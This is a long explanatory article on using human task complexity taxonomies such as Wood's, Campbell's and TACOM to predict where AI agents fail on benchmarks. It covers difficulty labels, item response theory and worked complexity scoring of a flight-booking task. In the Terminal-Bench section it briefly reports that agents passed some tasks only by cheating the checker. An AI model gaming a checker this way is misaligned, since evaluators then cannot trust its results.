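# Using human task complexity taxonomies to design evaluations of AI agents

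## Background: task complexity, task difficulty and how agent benchmarks rate their tasks

Task complexity taxonomies describe what makes a task complex, whoever does it. They come from industrial psychology and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. A typical taxonomy measures how many separate acts a task requires, how much those acts depend on one another, and how much the situation changes during the work. Robert Wood's 1986 model has a measure for each. Researchers wanted such taxonomies to help explain why people do well at some tasks and badly at others. People who build tests for AI agents have a similar problem. They want to predict which tasks an agent will fail, but they usually have only a label of easy, medium or hard. Experiments are needed to find out whether these taxonomies would predict failure better than such labels.

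In agent benchmarks, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps. It acts through a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and acts again. The term has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. For testing, the loop is what matters. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 agent benchmarks and includes only those in which the system works in an interactive environment and follows a cycle of observing and acting.

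The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. The main result reported is usually the share of tasks solved.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python programming tasks that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented, supplies a concrete case. One of its tasks concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user has reported that a function called kernS crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1), because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair. It has to find the function, work out the cause and edit the file. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees: one checks that kernS now returns the right expression, and others check that nothing which worked before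 has broken. The agent must pass all of them. (The company has since stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the reason: gains increasingly reflected how much of it a model had met in training.)

### Complexity and difficulty

Task complexity is a property of the task: the acts it requires, the information those acts call for, and the order they must come in. Task difficulty is how often given performers fail at it. Changing the scaffold can make tasks much less difficult for a model without changing their complexity. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI. The bug reports, code and hidden tests were the same both times.

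The argument for distinguishing task complexity from task difficulty is much older than language models. In *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research*, a 1968 research report published as an article in *Acta Psychologica* in 1969, the psychologist J. Richard Hackman compared four ways of describing a task. A researcher can describe the materials and instructions themselves (which Hackman calls the "task qua task" approach), the behaviour that success requires, the behaviour people actually show, or the abilities they need.

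Hackman rejected describing tasks by how people actually behave on them, though this was the dominant approach in research on jobs. In a study of how tasks affect behaviour, tasks are the independent variable and behaviour is the dependent variable. Sorting tasks by behaviour defines the independent variable in terms of the dependent one, so any explanation becomes circular. For example, people's failure on a task would be explained by its difficulty, when the task was classed as difficult only because people fail it. Hackman considered it only slightly safer to describe tasks by the abilities they need, since abilities, like behaviour, belong to the performer.

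The psychologist Irwin Altman questioned what anyone would gain from even a perfect inventory of a task's physical properties, since those properties are almost limitless and no rule links them to behaviour. Hackman acknowledged the practical difficulty but did not think it was a reason to stop trying. He found it most promising to list the behaviour a task requires, because those requirements depend on the task alone. Wood's count of required acts takes this approach. It works well when there is only one way to do a task, or one obvious best way, but this isn't true of many agent tasks.

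### How benchmarks set their labels

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, sorts 466 questions into three levels. One Level 1 question asks for the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the astronaut group that person belonged to, work out which member of the group spent the least time in space (leaving out those who never flew), and give that member's time in space in minutes.

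GAIA's levels are based on the number of steps and tools that human annotators used when they wrote the questions. Level 1 means at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 means roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit. Mialon and colleagues call these definitions loose, since a question with fewer than ten steps could still be placed in Level 3 if the web navigation was awkward. They also acknowledge that a step has no single definition and that many paths may lead to the same answer. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the intermediate facts, so the annotators' step counts did not describe how it reached those answers.

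Mialon and colleagues checked the levels by noting that the scores of models at the time fell as the level rose. GPT-4 with tools scored no more than 30% on the easiest level and 0% on the hardest, for about 15% overall. Two years later, the best agents in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached about 65% on the public part of the benchmark. The original check therefore applies to models that have long since been overtaken, and it would need repeating with each generation.

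Difficulty labels based only on the authors' judgement can still separate easier tasks from harder ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) labels 555 enterprise software tasks this way, and all sixteen systems it covers did worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The drop was 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 27 for GPT-4.1 Nano. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied overall, but on the 148 hard tasks Claude Sonnet 5 came second and GPT-5.6 Sol came ninth. Only seven tasks separated them, so the difference in rank is weak evidence. The labels don't identify what about the hard tasks made one model's score drop about five times as much as another's.

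SWE-bench Verified instead rates its tasks by professional developers' estimates of how long an engineer would need to decide on a fix and write it. The developers put 196 of the 500 tasks under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that longer estimates went with larger fixes: an average of 5 changed lines of code in the shortest category, 14 in the next, and 50 in the category from one to four hours. The estimates seem to predict actual time less well. When the evaluation group METR had engineers do four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, and Brand and Denain note that nobody specified how well those engineers knew the code. According to OpenAI, the estimates also assume that the engineer is able to find the solution.

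Even a perfect time estimate would combine every source of difficulty into one number. A person might spend an hour reading unfamiliar code or making forty small edits, and there is no particular reason to expect the two tasks to be equally hard for an agent.

Step counts look more objective, but they tracked model accuracy well in one test and poorly in another. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, grades each task by the number of key operations an expert needs: up to 6 is easy, 7 to 12 medium, and 13 or more hard. Accuracy fell from each level to the next for all 11 models. With three attempts allowed per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 84%, 71% and 51% at the three levels, and the weakest model, a small one from the Qwen family, solved 64%, 44% and 12%. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a test on Indian financial regulation in which annotators graded 406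 items by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of 12 models. The items were questions rather than agent tasks, so the result applies to agents only indirectly, but it suggests that "step" means different things in different tests. A step count also ignores how the steps connect. Thirteen lookups that the agent can do in any order get the same label as a chain of thirteen in which an early mistake makes every later step wrong.

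The other common method is to run some models and rate the tasks they fail as hard. *MobileGym* (2026) sorts 256 smartphone tasks into four levels by the average results of eight models, and describes the levels as "diagnostic strata rather than intrinsic labels". *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) shows how much such labels depend on the choice of models. It ran five models five times each on 381 web tasks and counted a task as easy only if every model solved it every time, which was true of 14 tasks. When it split the tasks by one model's scores at a time, the split was different for each model and a task that was easy for one was rarely easy for another, so a label based on one model's scores largely reflects that model.

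A task can also have a 0% pass rate because the task or its infrastructure is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed without cheating. For 14 of them, the reference solution failed. Infrastructure failures accounted for at least half of the failed attempts on another 8, and agents could pass 4 more only by cheating the checker. For another 21, there was too little evidence that a working solution existed. The remaining 78 may be genuinely hard. On one of the discarded tasks, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any substantive work. Its pass rate was 0%, the same as that of a task with a working reference solution that agents had failed 33 times.

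This is Hackman's misplaced variable in a new setting. Scores are a good record of how difficult a task is, but they can't also be used to explain why it is difficult.

### What counts as predicting better

Almost any complexity measure with enough adjustable weights will fit results that are already in hand, so a claim that one predicts agent failure better than a benchmark's difficulty labels has to be tested on results the predictor has not seen. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses two such tests. The easier one hides a fifth of a benchmark's tasks, fits the predictor on the rest, predicts the results on the hidden fifth, and repeats this until every task has been hidden once. This matches the situation of someone adding tasks to a benchmark that agents have already taken. The harder test hides an entire benchmark, which matches the situation of someone building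 a new one from nothing.

The predictor also needs to be compared with baselines. The benchmark's own difficulty label is the obvious one, but simpler baselines can match or beat a more elaborate predictor. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) uses the length of the task's text. Longer tasks often need longer descriptions, so a complexity score might only reflect text length. Another baseline gives every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, which separates hard benchmarks from easy ones but cannot rank the tasks within a benchmark. Ge and colleagues use each agent's average success rate on the tasks whose results are not hidden. They also fit a model with the hidden results included, as an upper bound on what methods of their kind could achieve. All the methods must be tested on the same tasks and agents, and whoever scores the complexity must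 not know how the agents did, because that knowledge could reintroduce Hackman's problem.

What the predictor has to hit is usually a difficulty value from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that puts performers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. The simplest version has one parameter per task:

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

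An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On a task of difficulty 0.5, an agent with ability 1.5 is 1 point above the difficulty and succeeds 73% of the time. An agent with ability 0 is half a point below and succeeds 38% of the time. On a task of difficulty 2.5, their success rates fall to 27% and 8%. Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so a fitting procedure looks for the values that best explain which agents solved which tasks. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the chance of success, so Krsteski and Meyer fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero.

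The one-parameter model makes the strong assumption that a stronger agent has a better chance of success on every task. It therefore cannot represent the kind of reshuffling that *CRM-Agent-Bench* found among hard tasks, except as chance variation. The fitted difficulty also includes the effect of anything else that makes agents fail. A task with a broken checker comes out as very difficult, and a complexity measure that rates it as simple will appear to be at fault.

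Three statistics measure how well the predictions match the outcomes. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. For example, if the predictions were 0.9 and 0.4 for two successes and 0.6 and 0.2 for two failures, three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A predictor can get a high AUC using only information about which agents are strong.

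The share of variance explained measures how much smaller a predictor's squared errors are than those from predicting the average every time. A share of 0.5 means that the total squared error is half as large. Hackman, for example, reported that differences among three types of task accounted for up to 50% of the variance in some aspects of what groups produced. The share can be negative on held-out tasks, when the predictions are worse than the average.

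Rank correlation measures only how well the order of predicted difficulty matches the order of observed difficulty. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. For example, if five tasks have the observed order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the predicted order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in the observed ranks that the predicted ranks account for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

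Human measures of difficulty are inconsistent predictors of how difficult questions are for language models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted IRT difficulties to the answers of thousands of models on six question-answering tests and compared them with human measures: school grade, expert rating, length and number of reasoning steps. The number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Answer length reached 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Most of the other correlations were weak. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) likewise holds that human labels mainly capture what people find hard. None of these tests involved agents, and length may well add difficulty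 to a job of thirty dependent actions in a way that it doesn't to an exam question. That would have to be shown on agent tasks, though, and a measure that rises with difficulty on one benchmark could easily fall with it on another.

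## Wood's three kinds of complexity, worked through on an agent task

*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) describes a task by its products, the acts it requires and the information cues those acts call for. A product is the result of the work, such as an object or a decision. An act is a pattern of behaviour with an identifiable purpose. An information cue is a fact about the things a person is working with, which the person can use to make a judgement. These definitions follow *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020), which adapts Wood's model to conversations between a worker and a remote helper.

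To see how the scoring works, suppose an AI agent has access to a user's email and calendar and to a flight booking site. The user writes that the airline has cancelled their flight to Madrid and asks the agent to book another that lands at least two hours before their meeting with Marta and costs no more than £250. The agent should then correct the calendar and tell Marta the new arrival time. The products are a ticket, a corrected calendar entry and an email. These products determine which acts the task requires. If the user hadn't mentioned telling Marta, the task wouldn't include writing to her.

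| Act | Information cues | Number of cues | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cancellation email | route, travel date | 2 | nothing |
| Find the meeting in the calendar | meeting start time | 1 | nothing |
| Search for flights | route, travel date | 2 | reading the email |
| Choose a flight | arrival time, fare, meeting start time, two-hour margin, £250 limit | 5 | searching, finding the meeting |
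| Book the flight | flight number, passport number | 2 | choosing |
| Correct the calendar | departure time, arrival time | 2 | booking |
| Email Marta | arrival time, Marta's address | 2 | booking |

The dependencies look like this:

```
read email ---> search ---+
                          +--> choose ---> book ---+--> correct calendar
find meeting -------------+                        +--> email Marta
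```

Some of the arrows carry information. For example, the agent can't search until it knows the route. Others only fix the order. The agent could write to Marta as soon as it has chosen a flight, since it then knows the arrival time, but if the booking failed she would have the wrong time.

### The formulas

Component complexity measures how much the task contains. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, who used Wood's model in a study of factory managers, compute it by adding up the cues that each act requires:

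component complexity = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here n is the number of distinct acts and wᵢ is the number of distinct cues that act i requires. For the flight task, the sum is 2 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16. Choosing a flight contributes 5, almost a third of the total.

Coordinative complexity measures how the acts depend on one another. Figliè and colleagues count one point each time one act requires another. The diagram shows six of these dependencies as arrows, so the flight task scores 6.

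Dynamic complexity measures how much all of this changes while the work is under way. If nothing changes, it is 0. The total is a weighted sum:

total = α × component + β × coordinative + γ × dynamic

Figliè and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 2, values they attribute to Wood, so one dependency counts as much as two cues. With these weights the flight task scores 16 + 2 × 6 = 28. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, give the same weighted sum but find it unclear from Wood how the three dimensions relate to one another, so they report three separate numbers and no total. A total is meaningful only alongside its weights, and even if one dependency were worth two cues for people, there would be no particular reason to expect the same for language models.

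The coordinative score distinguishes thirteen independent lookups from thirteen that must be done in sequence, even though both tasks have the same step count. Suppose each lookup needs two cues of its own. If the agent can do the lookups in any order, the component score is 26, the coordinative score is 0 and the total is 26. If each lookup after the first needs the previous answer, there are twelve dependencies and the total is 50.

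### The fare changes

Now suppose the agent has chosen a £210 flight and reached the payment page when the fare rises to £290, which is over the limit. It searches again. The only flight that now costs under £250 and lands in time requires changing planes in Barcelona, so the agent has to check that the connection is long enough. This check is a new act with three cues: when the first plane lands, when the second leaves, and how long the airport says a transfer takes. It also adds two dependencies, because the check depends on the search results and the choice depends on the check. Searching and choosing again add nothing, because the formula counts distinct acts and these are the same acts with new values.

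In its new form, the task has a component score of 19 and a coordinative score of 8. When a task changes, Salimzadeh and colleagues report its lowest component and coordinative scores, then add the differences between the highest and lowest of each to get the dynamic score. The flight task therefore scores 16 for component complexity, 6 for coordinative complexity and (19 − 16) + (8 − 6) = 5 for dynamic complexity. Figliè and colleagues needed no weight for dynamic complexity, because nothing changed during their tasks. If this weight, γ, is 1, the total rises from 28 to 33, and if it is 3, the total rises to 43.

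A smaller rise, from £210 to £240, shows a gap in this method. The flight is still within the limit, so the acts, cues and dependencies don't change, and the difference is 0. Yet Salimzadeh and colleagues also hold that dynamic complexity is above zero whenever a cue's value changes during the task, which would give this version at least 1. There is some case for this, because *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) describes dynamic complexity as creating a need to monitor the situation and adapt to it, and an agent has to check the fare again to find out whether the rise matters. An agent that never checks again would stay within the limit at £240 but overspend at £290.

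A task can also gain dynamic complexity by becoming simpler. If the airline reinstated the original flight while the agent was searching, most of the remaining acts would become unnecessary. The difference between the highest and lowest scores would be large even though the agent had less to do.

### How two analysts could count differently

Every number above has defensible alternatives. Arrival time, for example, appears in three acts, so the score depends on whether repeated cues are counted again. Counting each cue once for the whole task gives a component score of 11 instead of 16. Figliè and colleagues say they count repeated use of a cue once, but they apply this rule within each act. One of their tasks has four cues, two acts and a component score of 7, which is possible only if some cues count twice. Applying the rule to the whole task would give 4.

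Counting dependencies leaves even more room for judgment. The six arrows in the diagram show only the direct dependencies. But reading the email also has to come before choosing, booking, correcting the calendar and writing to Marta, so an analyst could reasonably count every pair of acts whose order is fixed. That gives 18 pairs, which triples the coordinative score and raises the total from 28 to 52.

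Salimzadeh and colleagues use the number of steps as the coordinative score instead of counting dependencies. In their example, someone predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, looks at an algorithm's prediction, and makes a final decision. The task has eight cues (seven facts about the defendant, plus the algorithm's prediction) and three steps, and nothing changes, so they score it 8, 3 and 0. Their method makes little difference for the flight task, which has seven steps and six arrows. But both versions of the thirteen-lookup task have thirteen steps, so the score can't distinguish lookups that an agent can do in any order from lookups that form a chain.

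The work can also be divided more or less finely. Searching and choosing could be a single act, "find a suitable flight", and booking could be three: selecting the flight, entering the passport number and paying with a card.

| Way of counting | Component | Coordinative | Total (α = 1, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 16 | 6 | 28 |
| Each cue once for the whole task | 11 | 6 | 23 |
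| Steps instead of dependencies | 16 | 7 | 30 |
| Searching and choosing merged | 16 | 5 | 26 |
| Searching and choosing merged, each cue once | 11 | 5 | 21 |
| Booking split into three acts | 17 | 8 | 33 |
| Every fixed order, direct or not | 16 | 18 | 52 |

The highest total is about two and a half times the lowest, for the same task and weights. The choice of rule can also change the order of tasks in a benchmark, and so any rank correlation, because the totals don't all change by the same proportion. The thirteen independent lookups score 26 under most of these rules, since they share no cues and have no dependencies. The flight task ranks above them when it scores 28 and below them when it scores 23. Changing β from 2 to 1 also reverses the order, because the flight task then scores 22.

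Some published rules produce far larger swings. When a task requires people to consider how features relate, Salimzadeh and colleagues count every combination of features as a cue, so n features make 2ⁿ − 1 cues. Two features therefore make three cues, and seven make 127. One version of the reoffending task let people alter the defendant's details and watch the algorithm's prediction change. It received a dynamic score of 120 (127 − 7), while the other six versions received 0. Salimzadeh and colleagues also scored the tasks in 127 articles on how people make decisions with the help of AI. About 95% had a dynamic score between 0 and 2, but the outliers ranged from 12 to 1,890. If a regression included those outliers, its results might mostly reflect them.

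They also count each repetition of a task as a step, which is why a study with 210 quality-control questions has a coordinative score of 420. They note that many repetitions can cause mental fatigue and harm performance, and advise researchers to keep the number reasonable. This advice is sensible for people who answer 210 questions in a row, but the repetitions are independent for an agent that starts each question with an empty memory.

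Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that identifying cues and steps can be subjective. They went through more than 30 articles, revising their rules as they met new cases, before settling on a final version. Written rules like these make scores repeatable, but the rules could still be wrong.

The tools raise a harder problem, because they can change what the cues are. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (2017), a paper on how to define the complexity of problem-solving scenarios, argues that what counts as an information cue depends on the kind of task, the system and the situation. Suppose the booking site can hide every flight that lands too late or costs too much. The agent then enters two limits and picks from the remaining flights, and no longer has to compare arrival times itself. If the analyst treats the site as part of the task, a better site makes the task less complex, but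 if the site is part of the scaffold, the task is equally complex and only less difficult. Either choice is workable, but scores from different benchmarks won't be comparable unless the analyst makes the same choice for each.

All these scores also describe the task as written. *Towards a Dynamic Theory of Enacted Complexity*, which draws on 15 months of observation and 2,428 tasks in a video game project, points out that researchers base measures such as Wood's on an idealised description of the task, separate from what people do when they carry it out. On the same task, which scores 28, one agent might search nine times and open the calendar at every turn, while another might reply to the airline's email, accept the replacement flight it offers and never visit the booking site. A score made this way doesn't depend on agents' results, but it may describe a route that agents don't take.

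### Scoring three factory tasks

Figliè and colleagues applied Wood's method in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o to answer three questions about a simulated factory. The easiest question was on which day in May the factory had consumed the most. The next asked which cutting machine would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, given how long each machine sat idle and how much energy it used while idle, and which would be second best. For the hardest, the managers had to assign three specialist crews, one each for maintenance, process and quality, to different machines, using a list of indicators for each crew and without picking two machines from the same family.

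| | Busiest day | Power-down feature | Three crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct cues | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Acts | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Component complexity | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Coordinative complexity | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Average accuracy | 89% | 85% | 49% |
| Median time in the pilot | 91 seconds | 184 seconds | 357 seconds |

Dynamic complexity was 0 throughout because everyone had the same data, which stopped at 11:00 on 5 November 2025. The dependencies are cases where a manager had to combine cues, apply a condition or compare options before answering. For instance, under the rule about machine families, the choice for one crew limits the choices for the others.

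Even here, a second analyst might get different numbers. The prompt for the three-crew task lists 16 indicators, but utilisation rate and good cycles each appear on two crews' lists. Someone working from the prompt alone could therefore count 14 different indicators, and might then add machine family as a fifteenth cue.

Accuracy fell as the score rose, and the managers also took longer and reported a higher mental workload. But accuracy didn't fall at a steady rate. It dropped by about 5 percentage points as the score went from 3 to 9, or 0.8 for each point of complexity, and by about 36 percentage points as the score went from 9 to 31, or 1.6 for each. Perhaps complexity reduces accuracy more once it passes what a person can hold in mind, or perhaps the weights are wrong. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

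The results also can't show that Wood's score is the right one to use. The number of acts, the number of cues and the length of the prompt all rank the three tasks in the same order, so any of them would have fit the results just as well. The managers also did the tasks in a fixed order from easiest to hardest, because the later tasks assumed familiarity with the earlier ones. By the third task, practice should have helped them and tiredness should have hurt them, and the design can't separate either effect from the effect of complexity.

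Another problem is that the right answer to the maintenance crew question depends on how the machines are ranked, whereas May has only one busiest day. The researchers ranked the machines with a formula that gave a weight of 40% to lost availability, 40% to downtime, 15% to the rate of alarms and 5% to utilisation. The prompt named these indicators but not their weights, so a manager who cared more about alarms could make a sensible choice and lose marks for it. Figliè and colleagues accept that other reasonable solutions may have existed, and they ask readers to treat accuracy as agreement with their scoring model. Some of the drop to 49% may therefore come from ambiguity in the question, which Wood's three scores don't measure.

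### Campbell's four sources

In 1988 Donald Campbell identified four attributes that make a task complex and derived a typology of complex tasks from them. The attributes are several possible paths to the goal, several desired outcomes, conflict among those outcomes, and uncertain links between actions and results. If each attribute is either present or absent, fifteen combinations of one or more attributes can make a task complex.

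The flight task has all four. The agent can use the booking site or accept the airline's offer. The user wants to be on time and stay within £250, and those aims conflict if the flights that land early are the expensive ones. If the only affordable flight has a tight connection in Barcelona, booking it might not get the user to the meeting.

Conflict is probably the most useful addition. The flight task, before any fare changes, could have two versions. In the first, the cheapest flight is also the first to land. In the second, the flights that land early cost £245 and a £90 flight lands ten minutes too late. The agent needs the same five cues to choose in both versions, so Wood's total is 28 in both. But an agent that sorts by price and takes the first result succeeds in the first version and fails in the second. If agents often do this, a measure that includes conflict would predict a failure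 that Wood's misses.

Campbell includes multiple paths as a source of complexity because they add options to consider. But they also give the agent another chance when one path fails. If the booking site crashes, an agent that can write to the airline may still finish. Having several paths could therefore make a task more complex but less difficult, and if an evaluation simply added this attribute to a complexity total, the attribute might turn out to predict success.

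These attributes are hard to measure. Nobody can list every path to a goal in an open environment such as the web, and how much two outcomes conflict depends on which flights are available. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) offers one way to score them. It gives 3 points for multiple paths, 3 for multiple outcomes and 4 for conflict, plus as many as 3 more for each, depending on how many there are. Bounded uncertainty is worth another 3 points and high uncertainty 5. The flight task would get at least 13 points for having all four attributes. The other 11 of a possible 24 depend on how the analyst counts paths and judges uncertainty.

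The same scheme also has a simplified version of Wood's score, which gives half a point per act for up to ten acts. This limit may suit short decision scenarios but would be a poor choice for agents, because a job of ten acts and a job of forty would both get 5 points. Long jobs are where evaluators would most like to know whether the number of acts matters.

### Liu and Li's ten dimensions

*A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) reports that Liu and Li's 2012 review collected 24 distinct definitions of task complexity, and that no formula for it is widely accepted. Liu and Li's framework has ten dimensions. The examples in the table apply them to the flight task, and the last column shows how *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* scores each one.

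| Dimension | Example in the flight task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Size | seven acts and eleven different cues | count, up to a limit |
| Variety | times, prices and addresses from three different tools | weight of 4 or 5 |
| Ambiguity | the calendar shows two meetings with Marta | weight of 4 or 5 |
| Relationships | the six dependencies | weight of 4 or 5 |
| Variability | the fare rises during the task | ordered levels |
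| Unreliability | the site displays an out-of-date fare | weight of 4 or 5 |
| Novelty | the booking site is unfamiliar | ordered levels |
| Incongruity | the email and the calendar give different travel dates | weight of 4 or 5 |
| Action complexity | the booking form has many fields | count, up to a limit |
| Time pressure | the site holds the seat for ten minutes | ordered levels |

Size, relationships and variability largely overlap with Wood's three scores. The others describe things that could easily make an agent fail without adding any acts to the list. For instance, if the calendar shows two meetings with Marta, the agent might plan around the wrong one and end up with a useless ticket, even if every later act is correct.

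The dimensions overlap, so one cause can raise two scores. A fare that rises while the site still displays the old one counts as both variability and unreliability. Most of the dimensions also lack a natural unit. A colleague can check an analyst's count of six arrows, but has no comparable way to check that ambiguity is 4 and not 5. Ten dimensions also require fitting ten weights, and a benchmark with a few hundred tasks may not contain enough examples of incongruity, for instance, to fit its weight reliably.

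Another problem with time pressure and novelty is that they depend on who is doing the task. A ten-minute hold on a seat doesn't constrain an agent that finishes in two minutes, but an agent that needs fifteen will fail. An evaluator can record the time limit in minutes, whatever the agent's speed. Novelty has no comparable measure, because the booking site is unfamiliar only to an agent that hasn't encountered it before, and outsiders usually can't tell what was in a model's training data.

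Chen and colleagues consider every purely objective measure, including Wood's, flawed because it leaves out prior knowledge. In their example, a novice working through the solution to 3x = 9 has to handle 15 interacting symbols at once, whereas someone who knows algebra retrieves most of the solution from memory. Only two of the 24 definitions that Liu and Li collected take prior knowledge into account.

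The criticism applies to agents too. When GPT-4 answered *GAIA* questions from memory, it didn't need several of the required acts and cues. Including familiarity in the complexity score would probably improve predictions for such cases, but the score would then differ between models and no longer measure the task alone. An evaluator who wants both better predictions and a measure of the task can score the acts, cues and dependencies once for each task, and separately record what each model is likely to have seen.

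## Control rooms and teams: do complexity scores predict human performance?

Nuclear engineers have spent about twenty years comparing complexity scores with what operators do. Control rooms suit this work because operators follow written procedures in an accident. A procedure lists the actions, their order and the information each action requires, so an analyst can score a task before anyone performs it. Jinkyun Park and Wondea Jung of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed TACOM, short for task complexity, to measure the complexity of tasks in these procedures.

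### How TACOM scores a procedure

*A study on the development of a novel task complexity measure* (Park and Jung, 2005) uses a two-step procedure as its example. In the first step, if the reactor's pressure has fallen below a set value, operators check that two safety signals are on. In the second, if the pressure is lower still and the first signal is on, they stop one coolant pump in each loop. If the coolant is also within 15°C of boiling, they stop all the pumps. Each of TACOM's five sub-measures gives this procedure a value.

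| Sub-measure | What raises it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Information | more information to process | 3.922 |
| Size | more actions to perform | 3.252 |
| Logic | more tangled sequences of actions | 2.085 |
| Knowledge | more knowledge of the plant needed | 4.885 |
| Decision | more effort to settle on a criterion for deciding | 4.563 |

Park and Jung calculate these values by drawing graphs of the procedure, such as one with actions as points and their order as arrows, and taking the entropy of each graph. Points that connect in the same way form a group, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of points in group i. The entropy is 0 if all the points connect alike, 3 if there are eight points that all connect differently, and 4 if there are sixteen. Doubling the amount of distinct work therefore adds only 1 to the entropy, whereas it would double the component score in Wood's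 model.

A later version, which Jang and Park (2022), in *Determining the complexity level of proceduralized tasks*, use, combines the five values like this:

scope = 0.716 × information + 0.284 × size

structure = 0.891 × logic + 0.109 × knowledge

uncertainty = decision

TACOM = √(0.621 × scope² + 0.239 × structure² + 0.140 × uncertainty²)

For the pump procedure, scope is 3.73, structure is 2.39 and uncertainty is 4.56, which gives a score of 3.60. Scope accounts for about two-thirds of the sum under the square root, so the score mostly reflects how much information and how many actions the procedure contains. Structure, the part closest to Wood's coordinative complexity, accounts for only about a tenth.

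### Completion time and workload

TACOM's strongest published result concerns time. Park and Jung took average completion times for 38 emergency tasks from recordings of operators' retraining sessions in a full simulator between 1999 and 2001. The scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the times and explained 77.5% of the variance. The 2005 version gave all five sub-measures equal weight, so nobody had tuned the weights to these times. The fitted curve was:

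time in seconds = 1.876 × e^(1.893 × score)

The scores in that version ran from about 0.9 to 2.6, and each extra tenth of a point raised the predicted time by about 21%. Some tasks were still far from the curve. Three tasks had the same score, 1.865, for which the curve predicts 64 seconds, but operators took an average of 22, 65 and 130 seconds to complete them.

Tasks with more actions usually take longer, regardless of their other features. Park and Jung don't report how well a simple count of actions would have predicted the same times, so the result doesn't show that the other four sub-measures were needed.

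*A Study on the Validity of a Task Complexity Measure* (Park and Jung, 2006) compared TACOM scores with workload. Eighteen operators rated 23 emergency tasks on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and their ratings rose with the scores. This is some evidence that TACOM tracks how demanding the work feels, but operators can still perform well on tasks that feel demanding.

### Errors

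TACOM predicts errors less well. Jang and Park used records of crews handling four kinds of simulated accident in a digital control room. They counted any action that could directly or indirectly harm the plant's safety as an error. Across 89 tasks, the crews made 71 errors in 973 attempts.

| TACOM score | Attempts | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 185 | 1 | 0.5% |
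| 3.0 to 3.5 | 244 | 18 | 7.4% |
| 3.5 to 4.0 | 162 | 12 | 7.4% |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 261 | 40 | 15.3% |
| Above 4.5 | 49 | 0 | 0% |

Jang and Park's comparison by score band stops at 4.5, but their counts for individual tasks include four tasks that scored higher. With those included, the AUC for predicting errors from the score is about 0.67, if attempts in the same band count as ties. That is clearly better than guessing, but much of the variation in errors remains unexplained. One task with a score of 4.389 produced 13 errors in 24 attempts, while another with a score of 4.387 produced 3 errors in 31.

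The curve that Jang and Park fitted looks much more impressive:

chance of error = 1 / (1 + e^(9.643 − 1.901 × score))

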